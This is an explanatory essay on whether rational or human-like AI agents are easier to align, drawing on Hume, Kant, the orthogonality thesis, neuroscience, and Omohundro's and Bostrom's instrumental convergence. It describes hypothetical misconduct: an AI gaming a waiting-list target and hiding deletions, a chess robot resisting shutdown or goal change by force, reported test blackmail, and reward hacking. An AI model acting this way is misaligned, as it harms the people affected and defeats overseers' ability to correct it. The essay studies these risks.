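# Whether rational agents are easier to align than human-like agents with emotions and biases

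## What the question asks

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behavior fit what people want, or ought to want. Since the early 2000s, researchers and philosophers have argued about what kind of agent would be easiest to align. One candidate is the rational agent, which forms accurate beliefs and chooses consistently in pursuit of its goals, whatever they are. The other is a human-like agent, which has some of the emotions, social feelings, biases and inconsistencies of people. They have drawn on moral philosophy, decision theory and studies of brain damage, and more recently on experiments with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

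Suppose a hospital puts an AI assistant in charge of its waiting list. The managers want patients to see a doctor sooner, so they give the assistant the goal of keeping the list short. That goal is almost right, because the list usually shrinks when doctors treat the people on it, but it also shrinks when somebody removes patients who haven't been treated.

Two assistants could take the job. The first pursues the goal with perfect consistency. It eventually works out that removing a patient from the list for missing a phone call is easier than finding that patient an appointment, and from then on it removes patients whenever doing so helps it meet the target. The second is easily distracted, anxious to please and capable of guilt. It forgets the target for days at a time, and when it does remove a patient, an angry letter from that patient makes it stop. But it also removes forty patients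 the night before an inspection because the manager seemed worried, then tells no one because it is ashamed.

The consistent assistant does more harm with the faulty goal, but the harm follows a single pattern. A manager who notices the deletions can trace them to the goal and rewrite it, provided the assistant does not interfere. The guilty assistant does less damage on most days because guilt sometimes prevents harm that a better goal would have prevented. But its failures come from fear and the wish to please, and managers may find them harder to anticipate.

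Published work also suggests that emotions, or states like them, can worsen an agent's conduct or improve it. The philosophers Constantinescu and Crisp, cited in the review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), observed that an AI without emotions would not be swayed by undesirable ones when making decisions, but would also be less able to act virtuously. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, altered emotion-like states inside one of its models. Its paper *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that strengthening the state for "desperate" made the model resort to blackmail more often in a test scenario, and that weakening the state for "nervous" had the same effect.

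Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whose work draws on neuroscience, describes the wider disagreement as a culture clash in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). One camp reasons from models of rational agents and expects powerful AIs to seek power ruthlessly. The other looks at people and current language models and sees that both can behave otherwise.

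### What "rational" can mean

Someone who calls a machine rational may mean that it chooses consistently, that its beliefs are free of bias, or that it has no emotions. These are different properties, and we often can't infer much about one from evidence about another.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, people are instrumentally rational insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends, and one way to understand this is as coherence among a person's attitudes and actions. Choices are consistent in this sense if an observer could describe all of them as the pursuit of one stable set of preferences. Suppose a customer pays a little to swap tea for coffee, then coffee for juice, then juice for tea, and ends up with the original drink and less money. These choices are inconsistent because no fixed ranking of the drinks explains all three trades.

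Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about alignment, distinguished two kinds of rationality in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (2009). Epistemic rationality improves the accuracy of one's beliefs, and instrumental rationality achieves one's values. His example of an epistemic failure comes from experimental psychology. People will judge it less likely that Bill plays jazz than that Bill is an accountant who plays jazz. Every accountant who plays jazz is a person who plays jazz, so this judgment must be wrong: P(A) ≥ P(A and B). Psychologists call a systematic departure from accurate belief or consistent choice a cognitive bias. Because biases are systematic, they do not cancel out over many judgments as random errors tend to.

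Emotion is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion, most of the great classical philosophers saw emotions as felt responses to significant events, and thought these responses could trigger bodily changes and behavior. Theorists today disagree about whether an emotion is fundamentally a feeling, a motive or an evaluation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes all three approaches as prominent, and treats it as an open question whether emotions make people more or less rational. The related term "evolved drive" means a motive, such as fear or status-seeking, that animals acquired through natural selection.

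Alignment work can leave much of this unsettled, because an assistant's guilt matters to the hospital's patients through what the assistant does. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* draws a comparison with the word "memory". A person who remembers something has an experience, whereas a laptop's memory is just a capacity to store and recall information. Similarly, a functional emotion is an internal state that affects a model's behavior as an emotion would affect a person's. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's results, reports finding such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

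An agent can have any of these properties without the rest. A nurse who reads the evidence correctly and always does what will most help the patients is accurate, consistent and compassionate. A badly built trading program has no feelings, but it may be inaccurate, overrating every company that is often in the news, and inconsistent, buying back on Tuesday at a higher price what it sold on Monday. An eighteenth-century doctor who bled every feverish patient out of real concern for them was compassionate and consistent, but acted on a false belief. Yudkowsky warns against the popular picture of rationality as acting like Mr. Spock, the unemotional character in *Star Trek*. People's values include other people, so achieving one's values need not come at anyone's expense.

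Tests of real models show how easy it is to confuse the properties. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had language models play standard economic games. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024, cooperated too much and responded only weakly to incentives. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers, came closer to maximizing its payoff. The games recorded only choices, which don't show whether GPT-4o cooperated because of something like kindness, a misreading of the rules, or a habit picked up from its training text. The two models therefore may not differ in the same way as the hospital's two assistants.

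### Expected utility

Decision theorists have an exact account of consistent choice under uncertainty. A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

An agent that follows the theory picks the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, staying dry without one has utility 10, and getting wet has utility 0. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

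If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, with dry with free hands still best and wet still worst. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. A designer who ranks every outcome correctly but misjudges how much better one is than another can therefore still get the wrong action from a perfectly consistent agent.

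Expected utility theory does not require selfish preferences. The encyclopedia's examples include someone who would rather give to charity than buy lavish dinners, and a parent who would die to save a child. The theory does not rule out monstrous preferences either, which is one reason it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that the theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable, and also denies that rational agents must obey it. The paper proposes aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Those standards are a different target from anyone's preferences, and the phrase "what people want, or ought to want" is loose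 enough to cover both.

### How language models acquire their dispositions

Developers train a language model rather than writing a utility function into it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing. Anthropic's researchers point out that doing this well takes some grasp of emotion, because an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. The model therefore picks up human patterns whether or not anyone wants it to. In post-training, developers train it further to play a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. They cannot describe the right behavior for every situation, and in those they haven't covered, the model may fall back on what it absorbed about people.

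Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a rule called the reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The scores may reflect human raters' judgments or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Either kind of score can be a poor measure of how well the model did the task, as the waiting list was. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well but fails at the task.

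*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that living things have values of their own because they produce and maintain their own components. On this account, an AI system does neither and has only acquired preferences, which it can adopt from its designers or users. If so, a language model has no evolved drives to overcome, though it has learned from a great deal of text by people who have them.

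### Five questions inside "easier"

"Easier to align" bundles together at least five questions, and the same trait may help with one of them and hurt with another.

The question is partly whether people can specify the goal. The hospital's managers did not, and perhaps could not. To make the goal safe for the consistent assistant, they would have had to foresee every way of shortening a list. A human-like assistant might fill the gap if it had an ordinary understanding of what hospitals are for and cared about it.

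Another question is whether developers can give an agent the intended goal once they have specified it. Training rewards behavior, and an agent could behave well in training for many reasons other than having that goal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, distinguishes this problem from the previous one by stating that a model may end up with mistaken beliefs or flawed values through "flawed value specifications or flawed training methods or both".

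Part of the question is whether people can predict what the agent will do. If they know a consistent agent's goal, they know what it will aim at, though a cleverer agent may pursue that goal in ways they don't expect. With a human-like agent, they can draw on their experience with other people, but only to the extent that the agent resembles a person. Askell and colleagues weigh a related choice between clear rules, which make conduct more predictable and violations easier to spot, and good judgment, which copes better with situations nobody foresaw. They generally favor judgment and accept some loss of predictability.

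Part of the question is whether people can correct an agent's mistakes. An agent is corrigible if it is willing to accept correction, change or shutdown from the people responsible for it. The consistent assistant has a reason to resist correction, which would make the list longer. Writers on instrumental convergence claim more generally that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and staying in operation. The anxious assistant might welcome correction or hide the evidence that it needs any. Askell and colleagues remark that people who are anxious about failing often behave worse than people who are self-assured, because fear distorts judgment.

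A small error in the goal can do more harm when the agent pursues that goal consistently. An agent that never lets up will reach any point where the goal and the managers' intention diverge, but a halfhearted one may never get there. Inconsistency is still a poor safeguard, since it did not prevent forty patients from vanishing before the inspection.

Safety researchers divide their work in a similar way. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate headings for defining a system's purpose, building the system, verifying that it works as specified, and controlling it.

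Writers take three broad positions. Some hold that a machine free of human emotions, biases and evolved drives would be easier to align. A reader who replied to Byrnes's essay argued along these lines that evolution left people with many serious failure modes, and that AI systems could have much more rigorous safety properties. Others, including Byrnes, hold that social feelings, above all the wish for other people's approval, keep most people from acting ruthlessly, and that a machine without such feelings would be harder to align. Still others hold that the outcome depends mainly on which goals training produces, and much less on how rational or human-like the agent is.

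## Whether reason without feeling leads to moral conduct

The hospital's consistent assistant reasons well but pursues the wrong goal. Philosophers disagreed about whether better reasoning would lead such an agent to a better goal long before computers existed, and writers on AI still start from the answers that David Hume and Immanuel Kant gave in the eighteenth century.

### Hume and Kant

Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason alone never moves anyone to act. It can work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discover what causes what. But a merchant adds up an account in order to pay a debt, and would have no use for the total if he didn't care about the debt. Hume inferred that reason cannot restrain a desire either, since only an opposing impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one,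 so he called reason "the slave of the passions".

A desire can still rest on a mistake. Someone may want a piece of fruit because it looks delicious, then stop wanting it on learning that it isn't. But a desire that rests on no factual mistake is not contrary to reason. In Hume's example, a person who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger may have made no error of reasoning.

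Hume's "passions" included calm desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, as well as strong emotions. People often mistake these calm desires for reason because they barely feel them. A machine could therefore fit his account without feeling anything, if a goal in its program played the role of a passion. Millican (2023), in *Hume*, warns that readers often take the line that reason is the slave of the passions to mean that reason is powerless. Interpreters also disagree about whether Hume thought reason could evaluate even the means people choose. What matters for alignment is whether reason can evaluate their ends, and on either reading Hume denied that it can, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*.

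Kant thought reason could lead to moral conduct without feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that he considered the supreme principle of morality, the categorical imperative, a principle of rationality. One version requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. On his view, immoral actions are irrational whatever the agent wants, and a fully rational agent would necessarily avoid them. He thought helping someone out of sympathy may deserve praise but has no moral worth, because sympathy coincides with duty only by accident.

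If Kant was right, making an assistant rational would do much to align it. A rational assistant would see that it must not cheat patients to meet a target, even if the managers had forgotten to forbid it. But Kant thought a rational agent needs more than accurate beliefs and consistent choices. Its will must also be autonomous, meaning that it gives itself the law it obeys. A flawless maximizer of expected utility would not be rational in this sense. And as the encyclopedia notes, Kant's argument seems not to fully answer a person who wants proof that morality binds us at all.

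The twentieth-century philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to reach a similar conclusion from fewer assumptions. He argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being in order to act, so it must claim a right to them, and consistency then obliges it to grant the same right to all other agents. Armstrong notes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that at least one researcher has used this argument as a starting point for work on AI morality. The step from needing something to having a right to it is doubtful. A chess program needs electricity to win, but it could secure a supply without believing it had a right to one.

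### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the Humean side its standard form in discussions of AI. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he called intelligence and final goals (those an agent pursues for their own sake) "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Many people seem to assume the opposite. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that better-performing AI will also be safer.

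Bostrom bases his argument on a definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can search for good plans whatever its goal, because it uses the goal only to rank them. If a designer replaces "cure the most patients" with "make the most paperclips", the agent searches in the same way but finds different plans. So a highly intelligent agent, on this definition, could have a goal that people would find pointless or appalling.

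Hume's theory rules out the objection that a very intelligent agent would learn what is good and that this would change what it wanted, but Bostrom did not want to depend on Hume. He pointed out that an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override anything its moral beliefs made it want, or might be highly intelligent without having those beliefs. An artificial system might also differ so much from us that nothing inside it corresponded to a belief or a desire.

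Bostrom also distinguished intelligence from richer ideas of rationality. Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, since the man could still be superb at planning, and anyone who has to predict his behavior needs to know about both his planning ability and his indifference to pain on future Tuesdays.

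Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down could hardly function. He therefore defends a narrower version, which excludes unmanageably complex goals and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Anyone who denies this version must name a goal that no efficient real-world system could pursue. They must also accept that a human society would fail to build such a system even if it badly wanted to and had a million years and enormous resources. Armstrong finds that very hard to believe, given how many strange things people already pursue.

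Circumstances can still restrict which goals last. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment, while the weak version holds that each pairing is possible in some environment. Their counterexamples challenge only the strong version. Suppose a more powerful AI can read a paperclip maximizer's code and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts a new goal. Changing its goal may then be the maximizer's best way to ensure that more paperclips exist.

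The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible and leaves open what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then arguing as if they had shown that hostile AI is probable. Bostrom's paper does make a claim about likelihood, that simple goals such as counting grains of sand would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. But that claim needs evidence about how developers build systems, and Bostrom was writing before they trained large models on human text.

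In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to excel at maximizing more or less any reward function, including a silly one. For example, game-playing systems have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as their designers intended. Dung leaves open whether the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence could come from an equally wide variety of rewards. If they could not, learning to do many difficult things would itself narrow the range of goals a system could have.

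### Whether an intelligent agent would revise its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis in one sense but deny that it supports the usual argument for AI catastrophe. That argument combines the thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Müller and Cannon think the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, meaning more of the kind humans have, which includes the ability to reconsider one's goals. But they think the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching the goals one has been given.

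Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program that plays the board game Go, AlphaGo+++. People who fear such a program imagine it having thoughts like "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that killing everyone would improve its chances, but never that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think beyond the game enough to worry about being turned off would not also consider whether other things matter more than winning.

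Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could have the thought and still find no reason to act on it. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and switching would usually produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. Similarly, if "better" means "wins more games" to the Go program, it will judge keeping a promise no better than breaking one when the number of wins is the same, and greater intelligence would only make it surer of this.

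The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't move beyond its narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximizer. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible. His mechanism protects a definite goal that the agent already has, and he doubts that people have any such goal. An agent with a mix of half-formed aims might reflect and change as people do, and Müller and Cannon's expectation is more reasonable for such an agent.

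Kant's hope could also take another form, in which superintelligence guarantees moral conduct. According to Häggström, this would require that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them (a strong form of moral internalism). Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward realism and about 41% toward internalism. If the two opinions were independent, roughly 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, which would make the share lower.

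Dung argues that even the full combination would not make us safe. Internalism, as Dung reads it, is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. Philosophers have long discussed the amoralist, who can explain why cruelty is wrong but doesn't care. Internalists reply that the amoralist uses moral words without really making moral judgments. They could say the same of a machine that wrote excellent essays on ethics and then killed everyone, but this would not change how the machine behaved.

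Moral conduct might also be bad for humans. Bostrom has considered the possibility that only pleasure matters morally. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then convert all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggested a compromise that would reserve the Milky Way for humans.

### People whose feelings are damaged or unusual

Dung mentions psychopaths as possible real-life amoralists, and neurologists have studied patients who lost part of their emotional life through injury. People have cited both psychopaths and these patients to argue that reason needs feeling.

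The best-known patient is a man the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Surgeons removed a brain tumor along with damaged tissue from his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Elliot remained highly intelligent and did well on tests of moral and social reasoning, but he could no longer manage his work or his money, and he described the ruin of his life without apparent distress. Damasio proposed that experience attaches bodily feelings, which he called somatic markers, to our options, and that these feelings steer us away from bad choices before we have finished thinking.

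His group tested the idea with a card game now known as the Iowa gambling task. Players receive $2,000 in play money and choose cards from four decks. Every card pays $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry fines. Ten cards from a high-paying deck bring $1,000 in winnings and $1,250 in fines, while ten from a low-paying deck bring $500 in winnings and $250 in fines. Players therefore lose an average of $25 a card on the high-paying decks and gain an average of $25 a card on the low-paying ones.

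Bechara, Damasio, Tranel and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, gave the game to ten healthy people and six patients with damage like Elliot's, and measured tiny changes in their sweating. The healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, and they started avoiding the bad decks before they could explain why. The patients never developed this sweating response. Three of the six eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

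Later experiments weakened this interpretation. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players more closely and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so they may not have needed an unconscious feeling to guide them. In *Different underlying impairments in decision-making following ventromedial and dorsolateral frontal lobe damage in humans*, Fellows and Farah (2005) noted that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players learn to prefer them and then have to unlearn that preference. When they reordered the cards so that the losses came earlier, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. The patients may have done badly in the original game because they had trouble reversing what they had learned, rather than because they felt nothing about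 the future.

The most influential test in research on psychopathy asks people to tell moral rules from conventional ones. Most people, including young children, say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would then be fine. Blair (1995), in *A cognitive developmental approach to morality*, put questions like these to ten psychopaths and ten other inmates of secure hospitals in Britain. Unlike the comparison group, the psychopaths did not draw the distinction, and they unexpectedly treated the conventional rules as if they were moral ones. Blair suggested that they may have wanted to seem reformed, in which case the test would have measured their desire to be released rather than their ability to tell the rules apart.

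*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) removed that incentive by telling participants how many of the listed acts were moral violations, so that condemning everything would no longer help. Among 109 imprisoned offenders, the total psychopathy score did not predict performance, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. This makes Blair's result a poor basis for saying that psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong. The evidence fits better with the amoralist, who knows the difference but is not much moved by it.

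The distinction bears on an argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, which Dung discusses. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that people learn to respond to facts and to moral considerations through connected abilities. If AI systems learned the same way, they would tend to acquire moral sensitivity as they became generally intelligent. Dung replies that moral understanding would still not motivate them to act morally, and Aharoni and colleagues' study of offenders gives that reply some support.

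But all of these people have had emotions. Elliot grew up with ordinary feelings and learned his morals before the surgery. Psychopaths feel anger and often have strong selfish desires. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults who are somewhat closer to an agent that never had emotions. Both had suffered prefrontal injuries before they were sixteen months old. As adults they lied and stole with little remorse, and unlike Elliot they also did poorly on tests of moral reasoning. This suggests that people need working emotional responses in childhood to acquire moral knowledge at all. However, the study describes only two people, and both still had human appetites and fears.

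A machine may not need feelings to do what feelings do in people. A simple program could play the card game well by keeping a running average for each deck. But the human cases cast doubt on the assumption that an agent that can reason about right and wrong will therefore do right. In people, something besides reasoning has to make the conclusion matter, and designers who leave out feeling need to find another way to do this.

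### Machines with something to lose

Damasio came to think that designers should give machines feelings, or something close to them. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) starts from homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, energy and other conditions within the range it needs to survive. The paper proposes robots with soft bodies full of sensors, which could register damage and would have to regulate themselves to keep working. Such a robot would have its own reason to prefer some outcomes to others, and Man and Damasio suggest that its internal signals could serve as an equivalent of feelings.

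This would give a machine concern for itself, which a psychopath also has. It would also give the machine a reason to resist being switched off, a motive that writers on instrumental convergence expect to arise even if no one designs it in. Man and Damasio thought a robot with feelings could become ethical if its designers linked those feelings to the feelings of others, so nearly all of the moral benefit depends on that link.

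Christov-Moore, Reggente, Vaccaro and colleagues (2023) observe in *Preventing antisocial robots* that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognize people's emotions and respond with suitable words or expressions. A machine that could do this with nothing at stake for itself would resemble a manipulative person who reads others well but feels nothing for them. They propose a vulnerable machine that is affected by signs of harm to others much as it is by harm to itself.

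Both papers are proposals, so they cannot show whether a machine's concern would extend to the right people. Human sympathy often fails to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume noticed that our generosity is limited and goes more readily to family and friends than to strangers. A robot that copied human empathy well might show the same partiality, for example by moving a doctor's cousin up the waiting list.

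### Whether human values are worth copying

Evolution could explain that partiality, and perhaps give us a reason to distrust it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine what evolutionary debunking arguments imply for AI. According to these arguments, natural selection significantly shaped our values, but it favors whatever helps creatures reproduce and does not track moral truth, so our values lack justification.

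In an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have grounds for it. Joyce and Sharon Street apply this reasoning to our moral values in general, while others apply it to particular values, such as selfishness, the urge for retribution, or the preference for our own species. If any of these arguments succeeds, a machine that accurately copies human values will copy the distortion too, whether or not it has feelings.

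Some philosophers object that these arguments prove too much, since the same reasoning would undermine many nonmoral beliefs. The premise about moral truth is also open to challenge. If suffering really is bad, creatures that evolved to avoid it may have ended up with a roughly correct value for reasons unrelated to its correctness. Street avoids this problem by holding that moral facts depend on our attitudes, so there is no independent truth for evolution to have missed. Dale and Saad doubt that this fully solves the problem, because the theory about moral facts might itself be a product of evolution.

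The sweeping version is also hard to apply. If all our values are suspect, designers can't fall back on telling an AI to follow whatever morality is really true, because choosing that instruction is another value judgment. Narrower versions are more useful because they leave designers with other values they can use to correct the suspect ones.

Dale and Saad also ask how an AI should respond when it encounters such a debunking argument itself. The ability to reflect on goals, which Müller and Cannon hoped might save us, becomes a hazard here. If people trained an AI to discard prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribal instincts, it might also stop treating friends and family as especially important, on the same grounds. Training it to imitate people would not solve this. If the people it copies ignore debunking arguments, it learns nothing about how to handle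 them, and the experts who do engage with them disagree.

They advise that an AI should err toward changing its values too little, and that people should be able to correct it. A wrong change could make a safe and powerful system dangerous, while a right one would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe. They suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AIs with very different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. An argument that misled one member would probably fail to persuade the others, so the parliament would do nothing. They acknowledge that this is little help where doing nothing is dangerous, as it is for a car on a highway.

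## Machines without evolved drives, 2001 to 2019

If natural selection distorted human values, a machine that didn't evolve might escape the distortion. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, built much of his early thinking about alignment on this hope. He thought people kept expecting a hypothetical AI that could rewrite its own code to have motives that only evolved creatures have.

### Selfishness as something evolution added

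Yudkowsky's main example was a punch in the nose. A person who is punched feels a rush of adrenaline and needs self-restraint not to hit back. A young AI might only note that a fist had struck its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. After learning more about people, it might realize that the attacker hit it on purpose and look for a way to change the attacker's mind. It could eventually learn that hitting back deters attackers, but it would then hit back only when this served its other goals. The instinct to retaliate is complex and evolved because it helped our ancestors, and Yudkowsky saw no reason for such an instinct to appear in a program by accident.

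Yudkowsky also attributed human selfishness to natural selection, which works mainly on individuals and so gives each person goals that revolve around that person. He argued that an AI would have such goals only if something put them there. Otherwise it would look after its own parts because they were useful, much as an office worker looks after a computer. He thought nobody could suppress selfishness for long in a mind that could modify itself, but designers would not need to if the AI had no selfish motives. Such an AI would also not resent taking orders, he argued, because people resent exploitation as a result of evolving in tribes where rank helped decide who got food and mates.

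The argument also applies to some biases. Yudkowsky imagined four equally able people who want to lead a tribe. One admits to wanting the perks, and another truthfully promises to do about as well as anyone else. A third lies about being the best, and others may notice. The fourth claims to be the best and mistakenly believes it. The fourth will probably attract the most support, so selection favors people who sincerely overrate themselves. An AI without this evolutionary history would have no particular tendency to overrate itself.

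By the same reasoning, an AI would lack some human traits that we might want it to have. Yudkowsky pointed out that any intelligent agent has reason to cooperate with others about as powerful as itself, even an AI that ultimately wants to exterminate humanity. But human friends also stay loyal when it no longer benefits them, which he thought was another evolved trait. An AI would have that kind of loyalty only if its programmers supplied it. Humans also have other instincts that limit their selfishness, whereas an AI whose only goal was its own welfare would, like a bacterium, have nothing to limit it.

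Yudkowsky thought a machine without evolved drives could still be dangerous. He described an AI that controls a city's traffic and whose only goal is to keep it moving. The AI might start running over pedestrians, without malice, because it had never occurred to the system that this was bad. It would also have a reason to protect its memory, despite having no concern for itself, because it couldn't model the traffic with less than 512 gigabytes.

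### How a goal can lead to self-preservation

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro built a general argument from reasons like this one. He presented it at a conference in Memphis that March, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), describes a chess-playing robot.

Suppose the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible, and it can predict the effects of its actions. It predicts that if someone unplugs it, it will win no more games. That future scores very badly by its goal, so it prefers actions that stop people from unplugging it. It doesn't need to fear death or value its own existence.

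Omohundro took the example further in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). If the robot expects somebody to keep trying to unplug it, killing that person would let it play more chess, and its goal doesn't penalize murder. More computing power and money would help it play better, which gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro thought it would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". He recommended giving such systems cooperative goals and constraining them with laws, as societies do with human sociopaths.

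Omohundro also considered whether designers could restrain the robot by making it feel sick at the thought of changing its own code. He predicted that it would treat the nausea as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to make the changes. But a second agent would not help if the robot felt equally sick at the thought of its code being changed by any means. A feeling would therefore restrain a capable agent better if it concerned the outcome and not just the agent's own part in it.

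Omohundro credited the researcher Carl Shulman with pointing out an exception to the rule that agents protect their goals. An agent in a conflict might deter its enemies by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting them see it. Yudkowsky had expected an AI to retaliate only as a means to its other goals, since a fixed urge would sometimes make it retaliate when that did no good. In Shulman's case, the agent might accept that drawback because the desire deters enemies, so it can have a good reason to become vengeful even though it didn't inherit the trait.

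Omohundro called self-protection and the other tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word was misleading because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He observed that most people feel no urge to file a tax return, but they do it because not filing would get in the way of other things they want.

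Bostrom named the general claim instrumental convergence. It holds that certain means make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, improving one's thinking and technology, and acquiring resources. The argument for survival applies to any agent that has a goal extending into the future and could do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. For software, he considered keeping the goal even more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops if another continues to pursue the same goal.

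Bostrom added several qualifications. An agent without easy ways to gather resources, or with rivals as powerful as itself, may not find it worthwhile to gather more. We can also know which means an agent will seek without knowing exactly what it will do to get them. And he was less sure than Omohundro that agents would make themselves more rational. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove their inconsistencies wherever this didn't take too many resources, because somebody might exploit them. Bostrom replied that an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who could exploit it may have little reason to do this.

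### Three cases out of four

A small example shows how staying on can be the best choice for most goals. Suppose a cleaning robot can either stay on and clean one room (the kitchen, the hall or the office) or shut down and leave all three dirty. We know nothing about what the robot wants, so we rank the four outcomes at random.

The four outcomes (shutdown, a clean kitchen, a clean hall and a clean office) can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Each outcome comes first in six rankings, so shutting down is best in six and staying on is best in the other 18, or three quarters of the total. Swapping outcomes gives the same result. If a ranking puts shutdown first, exchanging shutdown with any of the other three outcomes produces a ranking that favors staying on, so every ranking that favors shutdown has three counterparts that favor staying on. If staying on leads to n outcomes and shutdown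 to one, staying on is best in n/(n + 1) of the rankings. When n is 99, that is 99%.

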